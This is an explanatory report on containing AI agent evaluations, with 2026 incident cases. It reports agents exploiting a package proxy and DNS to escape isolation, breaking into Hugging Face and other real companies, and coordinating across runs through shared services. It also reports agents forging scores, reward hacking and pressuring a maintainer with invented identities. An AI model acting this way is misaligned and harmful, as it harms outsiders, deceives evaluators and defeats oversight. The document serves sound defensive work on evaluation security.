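# Hermetic environments, air gaps and isolated scoring in AI evaluations

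## The parts of an agent evaluation and the three measures

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell or a web browser, and receives a score for the outcome. The system under test, called an agent, is a language model together with the program that lets it use the tools. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to compare models and to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Unlike a chatbot answering exam questions, an agent runs code that nobody has reviewed. That code may affect computers outside the test or interfere with the scoring. It also tends to depend on software from the internet, which changes from week to week, so the same test may give a different result a month later.

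Evaluators can protect an agent evaluation with three measures. A hermetic environment contains everything the task needs, in fixed versions, and fetches nothing while it runs. Network restrictions block the agent's outgoing traffic or limit where it can go, and the strictest form is an air gap. Oracle isolation keeps the scorer and the correct answers where the agent can neither read nor change them. Evaluators often build all three together, but each comes from a different field, with its own assumptions about who might misbehave.

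### One run from start to score

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs in software repositories. In the example, the agent works on the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language. The interpreter is written in Go, and the agent has to extend it so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which picks every second letter, returns "ace".

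A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The harness is the program that starts the run, passes messages between the model and its tools, and collects the result. It first creates a sandbox, the container or virtual machine where the agent's commands will run. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, while a container shares the host computer's kernel and so isolates the agent less strongly. For the ABS task, the sandbox holds the interpreter's source code and the tools that build it. The harness then sends the task description to the model.

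The model's developer usually hosts it, and the harness reaches it over the internet. The model returns text, often with a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a directory or running a command. The harness executes the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces the next request. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

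The agent may need something that the sandbox lacks, such as a library or a page of documentation. Anything a task needs from outside its own files is a dependency. The agent can download software from a public repository or from a package mirror, which is the evaluators' own internal copy of such a repository. This source of packages is often the only outside system that the agent has a legitimate reason to contact.

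When the agent stops, the harness collects what it has produced, in this case the changed source files. The scorer checks this output against the ground truth, meaning the task's correct answers, hidden tests or secret strings, to decide whether the agent has solved the task. For ABS, the ground truth includes the value "ace". Some tasks need only a comparison. In a chess task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent writes the winning moves to a file, which a scorer can read without executing anything. ABS is harder to grade because the evaluators have to build the modified interpreter and run it. The agent's code therefore runs during grading, and Houlamy and colleagues point out that the agent keeps acting through that code after it has stopped work.

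A scorer can be a program, a human grader or a language model that judges other models, which is cheap to use at scale but brings its own biases into the score (El Filali and Bedar, 2026). In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar describe an evaluation as an instrument built from inputs, an inference method and grading logic. They count the initial state of the environment, including its files and caches, among an agent's inputs. On that view, two teams that give the same model the same task text in different sandboxes have run different tests.

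The harness also has to sort failures by cause, since a run can fail because the agent did poor work or because a container crashed. The harness of *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electrical engineering tasks, retries only failures caused by the infrastructure. Retrying the agent's own failures would give it several attempts and count only the best one, which would inflate scores.

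### Why the harness sits outside the sandbox

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as the main reason, because Inspect initiates whatever happens in the sandbox when commands come from outside. AISI also wanted sandboxes to be interchangeable, so evaluators can start with an ordinary container and move to a full virtual machine when the risk is higher, without changing the harness.

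Running the harness outside the sandbox also lets evaluators remove the sandbox's network access entirely. The harness holds the access key and the connection to the model, which runs on its developer's servers, so the sandbox needs neither. If the harness ran inside, the sandbox would need an outside connection, and the agent could reach a working key.

In SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' framework, the agent sends its model requests from inside its environment. A relay outside the environment adds the API key and forwards them. By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output, because a provider's service may also offer file storage and web search, either of which would let the agent get around a closed network. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, keeps the model and sandbox apart by a similar rule. Its model proxy is never placed inside a remote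 sandbox, and its developers disabled the one combination of settings that would break the separation.

AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect's tools and scorers run in the harness process, and only the work they hand over runs in the sandbox. Removing the container's network therefore affects only the container, and a web-search tool in the harness still reaches the internet. Saying that the sandbox has no network is different from saying that the agent has no internet access, and anyone judging an evaluation should check which is claimed.

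An agent may still be able to reach the harness, because the harness receives output from the sandbox. AISI warns that agents may in future use injection attacks to access Inspect's own code.

### Where the three measures come from

The word "hermetic" comes from software engineering, where a build is the process that turns source code into a working program. The documentation of Bazel, an open-source build tool, defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration, because it isolates the build from changes to the host computer. Such a system manages its own copies of compilers and libraries instead of using those installed on the machine. It also identifies its inputs by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their content, so that any change to them can be detected.

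The first draft of SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, was stricter. It required developers to declare every source, build step and dependency in advance, each by a reference that can never point to anything else, and to run the build without network access. But the draft called the network rule "best effort", meaning that it should deter a reasonable team from drifting into non-hermetic builds but did not have to stop a determined adversary. SLSA's current levels do not require hermetic builds, though its *Future directions* lists them as a possible requirement for a later level.

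An agent under test may behave more like the adversary than like the reasonable team. So although a hermetic environment is a good way to get the same conditions every time, it is poor evidence that nothing can get out. Consistent conditions are also hard to achieve, even with Bazel, a build system that offers hermeticity as a core function. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan analysed 150 million file-system calls from the builds of 70 open-source projects that used Bazel, and studied 2,439 dependency packages that were not hermetic.

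Evaluators extend the idea from the build to the whole run. This is harder because a build has known steps, while the tools an agent will need are difficult to predict. A hermetic environment also does not guarantee identical outcomes. The SLSA draft treated reproducibility, meaning bit-for-bit identical output, as a separate requirement, and an agent's run would rarely meet it. Evaluators can still hold constant the agent's starting situation and the materials it has to work with.

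Air gaps come from security practice. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control, for example when a person carries a disk across the room. By that definition, an ordinary evaluation of a hosted model is never air-gapped, because the harness has automated connections to both the sandbox and the model's developer. An air-gapped evaluation requires a copy of the model on machines inside the gap.

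The term is now used more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical" air gaps, which separate systems within a single network with methods such as encryption and access control. In AI evaluation, the term often refers to a sandbox in which software blocks egress (outgoing traffic). There are several levels between this and an open connection, and most use an allowlist, which blocks traffic to all destinations except those listed.

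Oracle isolation grew out of automatic grading. In 1960, Jack Hollingsworth of the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute reported in Communications of the ACM on a program that graded students' exercises on an IBM 650. According to the blog post *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), the grader loaded a student's program from punched cards, supplied input, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. The grader ran on the same computer as the program it graded, an arrangement that many agent benchmarks still have. Programming competitions later had to deal with submissions that attacked the grader. Houlamy and colleagues cite a survey of those attacks by Mareš, who advises separating the trusted grading components from the submission, sandboxing the submission, and connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface.

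According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), every software test has an input, a program under test, an output, and an oracle that decides whether the output is correct. This meaning is unrelated to the "Oracle" of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which is an AI confined to answering questions.

Agents make the old grading problem worse. Instead of the single program a contestant submits, an agent hands in a computer it has been modifying for hours. An agent with free use of a file system can also, in principle, open an evaluator within its reach and grade itself against it. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* concludes that isolation must be structural, because nothing makes an agent obey a written instruction not to look. Timing can provide part of that structure, as in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, where the grading material is used only after the agent has finished. Other evaluators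 keep the answers on a separate machine or in the harness.

### Three harms, and what each measure does about them

An agent damages outside systems when it deletes, overloads or breaks into something that is not part of the test. AISI says its main current concern is accidental damage to infrastructure.

A score can be wrong in either direction. An agent may pass without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also fail through no fault of its own. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a scorer that looks for a file at a path not given in the instructions.

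A result cannot be repeated if the packages, data or services behind it have since changed, because nobody can set up the same test again. A test can avoid one of these harms and still suffer badly from another. For example, an agent that is cut off from outside systems but can read the answer key will do no damage to those systems, but its score will be worthless.

The table splits the network measure in two, because a software block and a true air gap give different protection.

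| Measure | Damage to outside systems | False score | Result that cannot be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermetic environment | None: the agent needs nothing outside but may still have a route there | Partial: failed downloads no longer spoil runs, but answers left in the sandbox stay readable | Full: every run starts from the same packages, data and services |
| Network narrowed or blocked by software | Partial: the block can have gaps, and a permitted service may itself have internet access | Partial: the agent cannot look up answers on blocked sites, but can still read what is in the sandbox | Partial: nothing unlisted arrives during a run, but versions may change between one set-up and the next |
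| Air gap in the strict sense | Full: data crosses only when a person carries it | Partial: online look-up is impossible, but answers inside the gap may still be in reach | Partial: nothing arrives during a run, but versions may change between one set-up and the next |
| Oracle isolation | None: it guards the scorer and not other people's computers | Partial: it closes most routes to a forged pass, but weak tests remain | None: it does not fix what the sandbox contains |

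A transitive path is a route to the internet through a permitted service. Such paths are the main reason a narrowed network is marked as only partial protection against outside damage.

No measure fully prevents false scores. *BenchShield* (2026) compares six isolation mechanisms, each on its own, across seven aspects of scoring integrity. Running the scorer in a separate environment removes most of the exposed routes to a false score on four of the seven. None of the mechanisms eliminates scorers that award a pass when something breaks, or tests that do not measure the intended task. These results cover only routes in a formal model of the benchmarks, and routes outside the model also remain.

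Houlamy and colleagues tested their own design, SplitBench, with actual attacks. They gave adversarial agents all of the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the attempts that passed exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and the researchers found none that exploited a flaw in the framework. Attacks run by outsiders would be stronger evidence, but both groups of researchers traced much of the remaining trouble to the tests themselves, which isolation does not fix.

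None of the three measures prevents a model from using answers it memorised in training. Many benchmarks publish their tests and solutions, and a model that has trained on them can reproduce a solution even in a sealed sandbox with a perfectly guarded scorer. A hosted model is also the only component that a hermetic environment cannot contain. Its developer may change or withdraw it, and its outputs vary from run to run even when nothing else does. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* averages three runs on its security tasks, which evens out the variation but does not help if the model is withdrawn.

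All three measures also assume that the container or virtual machine enforces the boundaries the evaluators configured. Houlamy and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their design does not cover escapes through bugs in the kernel or container software, although they note that capable agents have already escaped from containers.

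## Deciding which measures an evaluation needs, with the incidents of 2026 as cases

Every restriction on an agent adds expense, takes time or makes the test less realistic, so evaluators have to decide how much containment each test needs. Testing whether an agent can extend a small interpreter requires less containment than testing whether it can break into a computer. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people. In September, OpenAI reported another breach, in a training run. All three organisations had some containment, but a different boundary was missing each time, so the cases are a good test of any method for choosing measures.

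### What to settle before the first run

An evaluator can choose the measures by working out what the agent could do at its best, which safeguards are off during the test, what the agent can reach, who would be harmed if it misbehaved, and what the consequences of a false score would be.

Evaluators rarely know an agent's best performance in advance, since the test is often meant to measure it. So they have to plan for an agent more capable than the last one they tested. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew.

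How far an agent goes to cheat also depends on how long it is allowed to work and whether its task has a solution. ExploitGym is a benchmark that asks agents to build a working attack on a program from a specified vulnerability. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model it tested. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another when looking for ways to cheat. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Evaluators should therefore confirm that each task can be solved within its rules. AISI is adding such checks, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires the same of outside evaluators.

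Developers ship their models with safeguards such as classifiers, programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous activity. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually switch the classifiers off to measure the underlying model. A research harness may also lack the standing instructions that a commercial product gives its model. After the July incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. OpenAI was testing its own products, and it describes some of the related experiments as preliminary. But if the effect is anywhere near that size, an evaluator who removes these safeguards needs the sandbox and network controls to stop many more attacks.

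To find out what an agent can reach, evaluators need to list every service the sandbox can contact, then everything each of those services can contact. The list should include package services, name-lookup servers, shared storage and the target machines in a hacking exercise. It should also include other runs, because agents that share a service may be able to communicate through it. Evaluators should draw up the list from the running system, since a design document describes only the intended setup.

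An evaluation may harm the evaluators' own systems or outsiders who have not agreed to the test and may never notice it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company made contact with two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion. A sandbox that protects the evaluators' network may give outsiders no protection.

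The harm from a false score depends on how the score is used. In a public ranking, a false pass misleads readers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low may lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards. In training, the score is the reward, so a false pass trains the model to cheat again. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted it, and the reward reinforced this behaviour.

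To test the longer-term effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its monitoring or reviews had shown to be open to cheating. Anthropic found that, in simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more so than before this training. Training with a scorer that can be cheated may therefore make a model harder to contain later.

These answers determine which measures an evaluation needs. A sensible starting point is the setup in Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators, a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Evaluators can then open whatever access a task needs and record why. If the agent might discover unknown flaws, a single software boundary is not enough. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. Two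 controls are independent only if no single flaw or mistake can open both.

Evaluators should not test a model with its safeguards off and third parties within its reach unless they can monitor each run live and stop it. If a score will influence a release decision or be used in training, the scorer needs its own isolation, however tightly the network is restricted.

For the ABS interpreter task, run on a released model with its usual safeguards, an ordinary container would be enough if it had the necessary packages already installed, no internet access and the tests kept outside. The agent needs only a few Go packages and has little reason to attack anything, and a false pass would mislead only the benchmark's readers. If a developer used the same task to train a new model, the scorer would need far more care.

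### Three kinds of boundary failure

An agent may end up somewhere it should not be because it broke through a boundary, because the evaluators wrongly believed there was one, or because they deliberately left one out. These failures can look alike from outside.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a simple connection test from inside the sandbox would have got through before the run. It would have been blocked if the agent later broke a real boundary, but not if the evaluators had only assumed the boundary existed. Evaluators who left a boundary out would have known without testing that the route was open.

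Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A simple connection test doesn't protect against an unknown flaw in the software that enforces a boundary, so a boundary that the agent might break needs a second one behind it. If evaluators have assumed that a boundary exists without checking, the easiest remedy is to test it. If designers left a boundary out on purpose, that decision needs to be reconsidered, because no tool will report an error when the system works as intended.

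### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the test. Each run had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and agents could install software from an internal package service. The service was a caching proxy, a package mirror that fetches missing packages from the internet on request, so it had the direct internet access that the sandboxes lacked.

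From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and reached the internet through it. There they found login details that other people had accidentally exposed. They used these details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

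The boundary between the package service and the internet was broken, and a routine connection test would probably have missed the flaw. But an evaluator who listed what the agents could reach, including what lay behind each service, could have seen the route through the package service to the internet without knowing about the flaw. OpenAI now writes that blocking direct access was not enough where shared services offered "transitive paths" outside.

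OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs had reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. In early July, after agents had taken control of the service and overloaded it, OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI had repaired individual flaws but kept the service, which is a poor defense against an agent that can find unknown flaws. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment.

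There was also no boundary between the runs. OpenAI had meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted the investigation on OpenAI's premises.

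The agents could communicate without breaking anything. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the makers of the package service had not designed it to keep its users apart, and an agent with permission to install packages could also leave messages. OpenAI therefore believed that the runs were separated when they were not. This mattered because agents shared stolen login details and together reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part.

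The attack on Hugging Face was also linked to scoring. In ExploitGym, an agent must submit a flag, a secret string meant to prove that it broke in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking in. They did not simply submit these flags, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for ready-made solutions. The investigators also understood that OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so a flag obtained by cheating would have passed.

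On either account of the motive, the agents went outside the test environment to obtain a false score. A weak scorer and an impossible task can therefore increase the danger to outsiders, so evaluators should decide on scoring and network access together. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts are therefore approximate, but there is little doubt about the scale.

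### Anthropic and Irregular, disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs. All three involved environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks on behalf of their developers. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. They were told in their prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding between the two companies.

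In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name as the company's web domain. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

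Claude used an open path and did not have to break out of anything, which Anthropic says distinguishes its incidents from OpenAI's. Both companies believed in the boundary, but neither had properly checked it. Trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment would have exposed the error before the first run. In its August account of security changes, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now expects its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

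The prompt made matters worse because its false statement about the network gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic has since asked evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, but it cannot replace a technical boundary.

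Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mostly to Claude's mistaken belief that everything it found was part of the exercise, but has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away considerable evidence that their targets were real. Its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped on its own, but it also continued in most re-runs. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on an agent to notice a missing boundary and hold back.

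The same assessment added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

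Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and blames human oversight for the choice of company name. Irregular says its staff normally check that a fictional name does not belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known domain. It adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot in logs full of legitimate attacks. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access.

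The low rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is believable. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, so a busy evaluator will still see an event that rare several times a year.

Irregular is less convincing when it traces the incidents to a single evaluation scenario, because Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached the public internet during tests by Irregular, and the company has not published a total count. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the matter as a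 problem in the evaluation supply chain, which seems right, since several competing developers depended on one supplier's network settings. A developer that buys an environment has to check what the agent can reach as carefully as it would in one it built itself.

### AISI's tests with the internet switched on, July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent practises breaking into systems, and ran seven models on them in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be off.

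In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them in its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models produced none in a combined 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

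In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. One agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Agents in different runs therefore communicated over the open internet, much as OpenAI's agents had done through a package service.

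No agent escaped its virtual machine, and AISI reports that none tried. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, but AISI had built no equivalent barrier between the agents and everyone else on the internet. The question of who would suffer matters most in this case, because the people at risk were strangers whose protection depended on their own vigilance.

The difficulty of the task also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules. That cannot be the full explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules.

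AISI opened the network to provide tools and to reproduce a real attacker's conditions. Evaluators can provide tools without open internet access by installing a good selection in the sandbox beforehand or by allowing downloads from a short list of sources. Reproducing an attacker's conditions is harder in a closed environment. If evaluators decide that this justifies open access, they need monitoring that can stop a run immediately, which AISI did not have and is now introducing. AISI already applied finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it will now require a positive justification for internet access.

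### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had rebuilt much of its network protection, but an agent in a training run still got a message out. The agent's task was to find information about a person from biographical clues in a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was not supposed to have access to the live internet and searched a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, and OpenAI's web filter blocked the request.

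The filter for name lookups had a gap. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a website's name into a numerical address, and even an isolated environment often includes a server for these lookups. In this environment, the server could reach the public internet. The agent used it to pass questions to the chatbot and, after getting an answer to a test question, sent 18 more.

OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the route through the lookup server was open from the start. A test lookup from inside the environment would probably have shown that. The case therefore fits best as a boundary believed to exist, although news reports describe the agent as having bypassed the restrictions, and it did work harder for its connection than Claude did in Irregular's environments. OpenAI had blocked the obvious route and overlooked a supporting service, as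 it had in July.

The run also had a scoring problem that drew less attention. The agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. It found the benchmark's dataset and scoring script in the stored copy of the web and searched them for the answer, apparently without success. Evaluators who give an agent a large copy of the web may also be giving it published answers.

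Accurate scoring did not prevent the breach. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Training had apparently not yet removed the tendency, so OpenAI still needed a barrier that could withstand the agent's attempts to get past it.

The direct harm seems to have been small, but OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the repair and done further security testing. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the breach.

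| Case | Missing boundary | Kind of failure | Measure that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Between the package service and the internet | Broken | A hermetic environment with packages supplied in advance, so that no service within reach has internet access |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Between runs that shared the package service | Believed to exist | A separate, read-only set of packages for each run |
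| Anthropic and Irregular | Between the evaluation environment and the internet | Believed to exist | A block on egress, tested from inside before every evaluation |
| AISI, July | Between the agents and people on the open internet | Deliberately left out | Tools supplied inside the sandbox or a short allowlist; if access stays open, live monitoring that can stop a run |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Between the name-lookup server and the internet | Believed to exist | Lookups limited to an allowlist, with a second independent block |
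| OpenAI, 20 September | Between the agent and benchmark files in the stored copy of the web | Probably believed to exist | Oracle isolation: removal of the benchmark's files from the copy |

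## Building an environment that needs nothing from outside

An environment needs nothing from outside if every file, package and service that a run may use is in place before the run starts. To build one, evaluators run the task with the network on, record everything it fetches, replace each item with a fixed local copy, and confirm that the task still works with the network off. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on his work with other Terminal-Bench contributors to argue that a good task should behave the same over time and on any hardware that meets its stated requirements, which rules out unpinned dependencies and live external services.

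### The steps, worked through for a Python repair task

Suppose an agent has to repair a small Python program that adds up a company's invoices by month. The program mishandles time zones, so it puts some invoices issued late in the evening into the wrong month. It uses pandas, a library for working with tables, and downloads exchange rates from a public website. The evaluators have hidden tests and a reference solution, which is a known correct repair.

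The environment's builders begin by listing what the task needs. They start a bare container with network access and send its traffic through a proxy that logs every request. In that container, they install the program, apply the reference solution and run the hidden tests. For the invoice task, the log would include pandas and its dependencies, the tools Python's installer downloads to build the program, the test framework, and the exchange-rate table. The program's requirements list might mention only pandas. The container must start with empty caches because the installer doesn't download packages it already has, so the log would omit them.

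The log includes only what the run fetched. Bercovich objects to reference solutions that write down a known answer without investigating the problem, because they can hide that the instructions are incomplete. Such a solution would also leave gaps in the log, since it fetches almost nothing. Even a good reference solution takes only one approach, and an agent may prefer a different library or debugger. A few trial runs with a low-risk model and a monitored network can show what else agents try to install.

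The evaluators then pin every item on the list to an exact version and a hash, including the packages that pandas depends on, because a new release of any of them could change the program's behaviour. Python's package installer, pip, can reject a package if its hash differs from the recorded one. The exchange rates change daily, so the evaluators save one copy of the table, record its hash and set the program to read the saved file.

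They then build the image, which is the packaged file system from which each container starts. For Docker, a widely used container system, the recipe could look like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:...
COPY wheels/ /opt/wheels/
COPY requirements.txt /opt/
RUN pip install --no-index --find-links=/opt/wheels \
    --require-hashes -r /opt/requirements.txt
COPY task/ /workspace/
```

The first line selects a base image by its hash. The next two copy in the downloaded packages and the pinned list, and the `pip` command installs from those copies without contacting a repository. The last line adds the broken program and the exchange-rate table. Evaluators should download the packages inside the same base image, since many Python packages come in different builds for different operating systems and processors. The reference solution and hidden tests stay out of the image because the agent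 could read them there.

The evaluators now cut the network with Docker's `--network none` option, which leaves the container connected only to itself. They temporarily mount the reference solution and the tests and run both again. If the tests pass, the image contains everything this solution needs. If they fail, the error message often identifies the missing item, which the evaluators add to the list before the next build. They should also check that the tests fail on the unrepaired program.

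One successful run is weak evidence, because some faults appear only occasionally. Bercovich recommends checking that a task's tests can run hundreds of times without a failure caused by a crash or a short time limit. The run is also worth repeating with the clock moved forward, because a test that compares a date on an invoice with today's date may pass this week and fail next year.

Finally, the evaluators freeze the image by its digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents, because the image's name can later point to something else. Rebuilding from the same recipe usually produces a different digest, if only because the files have new timestamps, so evaluators should store the finished image in a registry they control and record the digest with every score. If they later change the image, they should record the new digest and run the reference solution again. Bercovich also advises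 rerunning the reference solution after closing a loophole, because the fix may make the task impossible.

### Four ways to supply packages

The finished image holds the packages that the evaluators foresaw. An agent may reasonably want others, and evaluators can supply them in several ways.

| Way of supplying packages | What the agent can still install | What the runs share | What reaches the internet |
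|---|---|---|---|
| Everything installed in the image | Nothing new, apart from code it writes itself | The same starting files, with a separate writable copy for each run | Nothing |
| Read-only snapshot mounted for each run | Anything in the snapshot | Files that no run can change | Nothing |
| Mirror with fixed contents | Anything the mirror holds | A running server, with its accounts, logs and software flaws | Nothing, provided the server has no outside connection |
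| Caching proxy that fetches live | Almost any public package, including new releases | A running server and a cache that changes with each run's requests | The proxy |

Installing everything in the image suits tasks with predictable needs. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to turn software patches into working attacks, has a separate image for each target program, with the program's dependencies, a debugger, Python and common shell tools installed. An agent that works best with another tool must do without it, which may lower its score for reasons unrelated to its skill.

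A snapshot gives the agent more choice. It is a folder of package files that the agent's installer uses instead of the internet. There is no server for the agent to attack, and because the folder is read-only, agents cannot use it to leave messages for one another. However, evaluators must choose the packages in advance and include all their dependencies. For the invoice task, they could add a few other date and table libraries and the usual debugging tools.

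A mirror with fixed contents is convenient for an organisation that runs many benchmarks because one server can supply them all, but agents can misuse that server. OpenAI's agents built their message board on the company's package service, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and withdrew the login, but agents were leaving messages on the new version within three days. Fixing the mirror's contents would have prevented this only if the server had also rejected every attempt to store data.

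A caching proxy gives agents the widest choice of packages and requires the least work from evaluators, but it is the only option in the table that needs an internet connection during the run. Its contents change with the public repository and with what earlier runs have requested, so two runs a month apart may install different versions of the same package. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that people usually judge an allowlist by what data could leave through each entry and overlook the transitive paths behind those entries.

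For most evaluations, it is best to install the common packages in the image and provide a read-only snapshot of the less common ones. A fixed mirror makes sense when the snapshot is too large to mount for every run. A live proxy is hard to justify unless the task involves choosing among current public packages.

### Did OpenAI's evaluations need a proxy?

The attack on Hugging Face began with a caching proxy, so critics asked why OpenAI had included one in a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had described the proxy as the sealed environment's only network path, according to The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

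Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to it was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. He proposed that agents send requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. OpenAI acknowledged The Stack's questions about its sandboxes but did not answer them.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in its August technical report. The package service let agents install what they needed, reduced direct contact with outside systems and made the research platform more reliable. The platform served many kinds of training and evaluation, some of which needed packages or web pages, and OpenAI set the restrictions separately for each.

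GitLab, which sells software-development tools, takes a position between the two. It would keep the proxy but limit the proxy's outgoing connections to the package registries it serves. GitLab would also block requests that an ordinary installer never makes, such as administrative requests.

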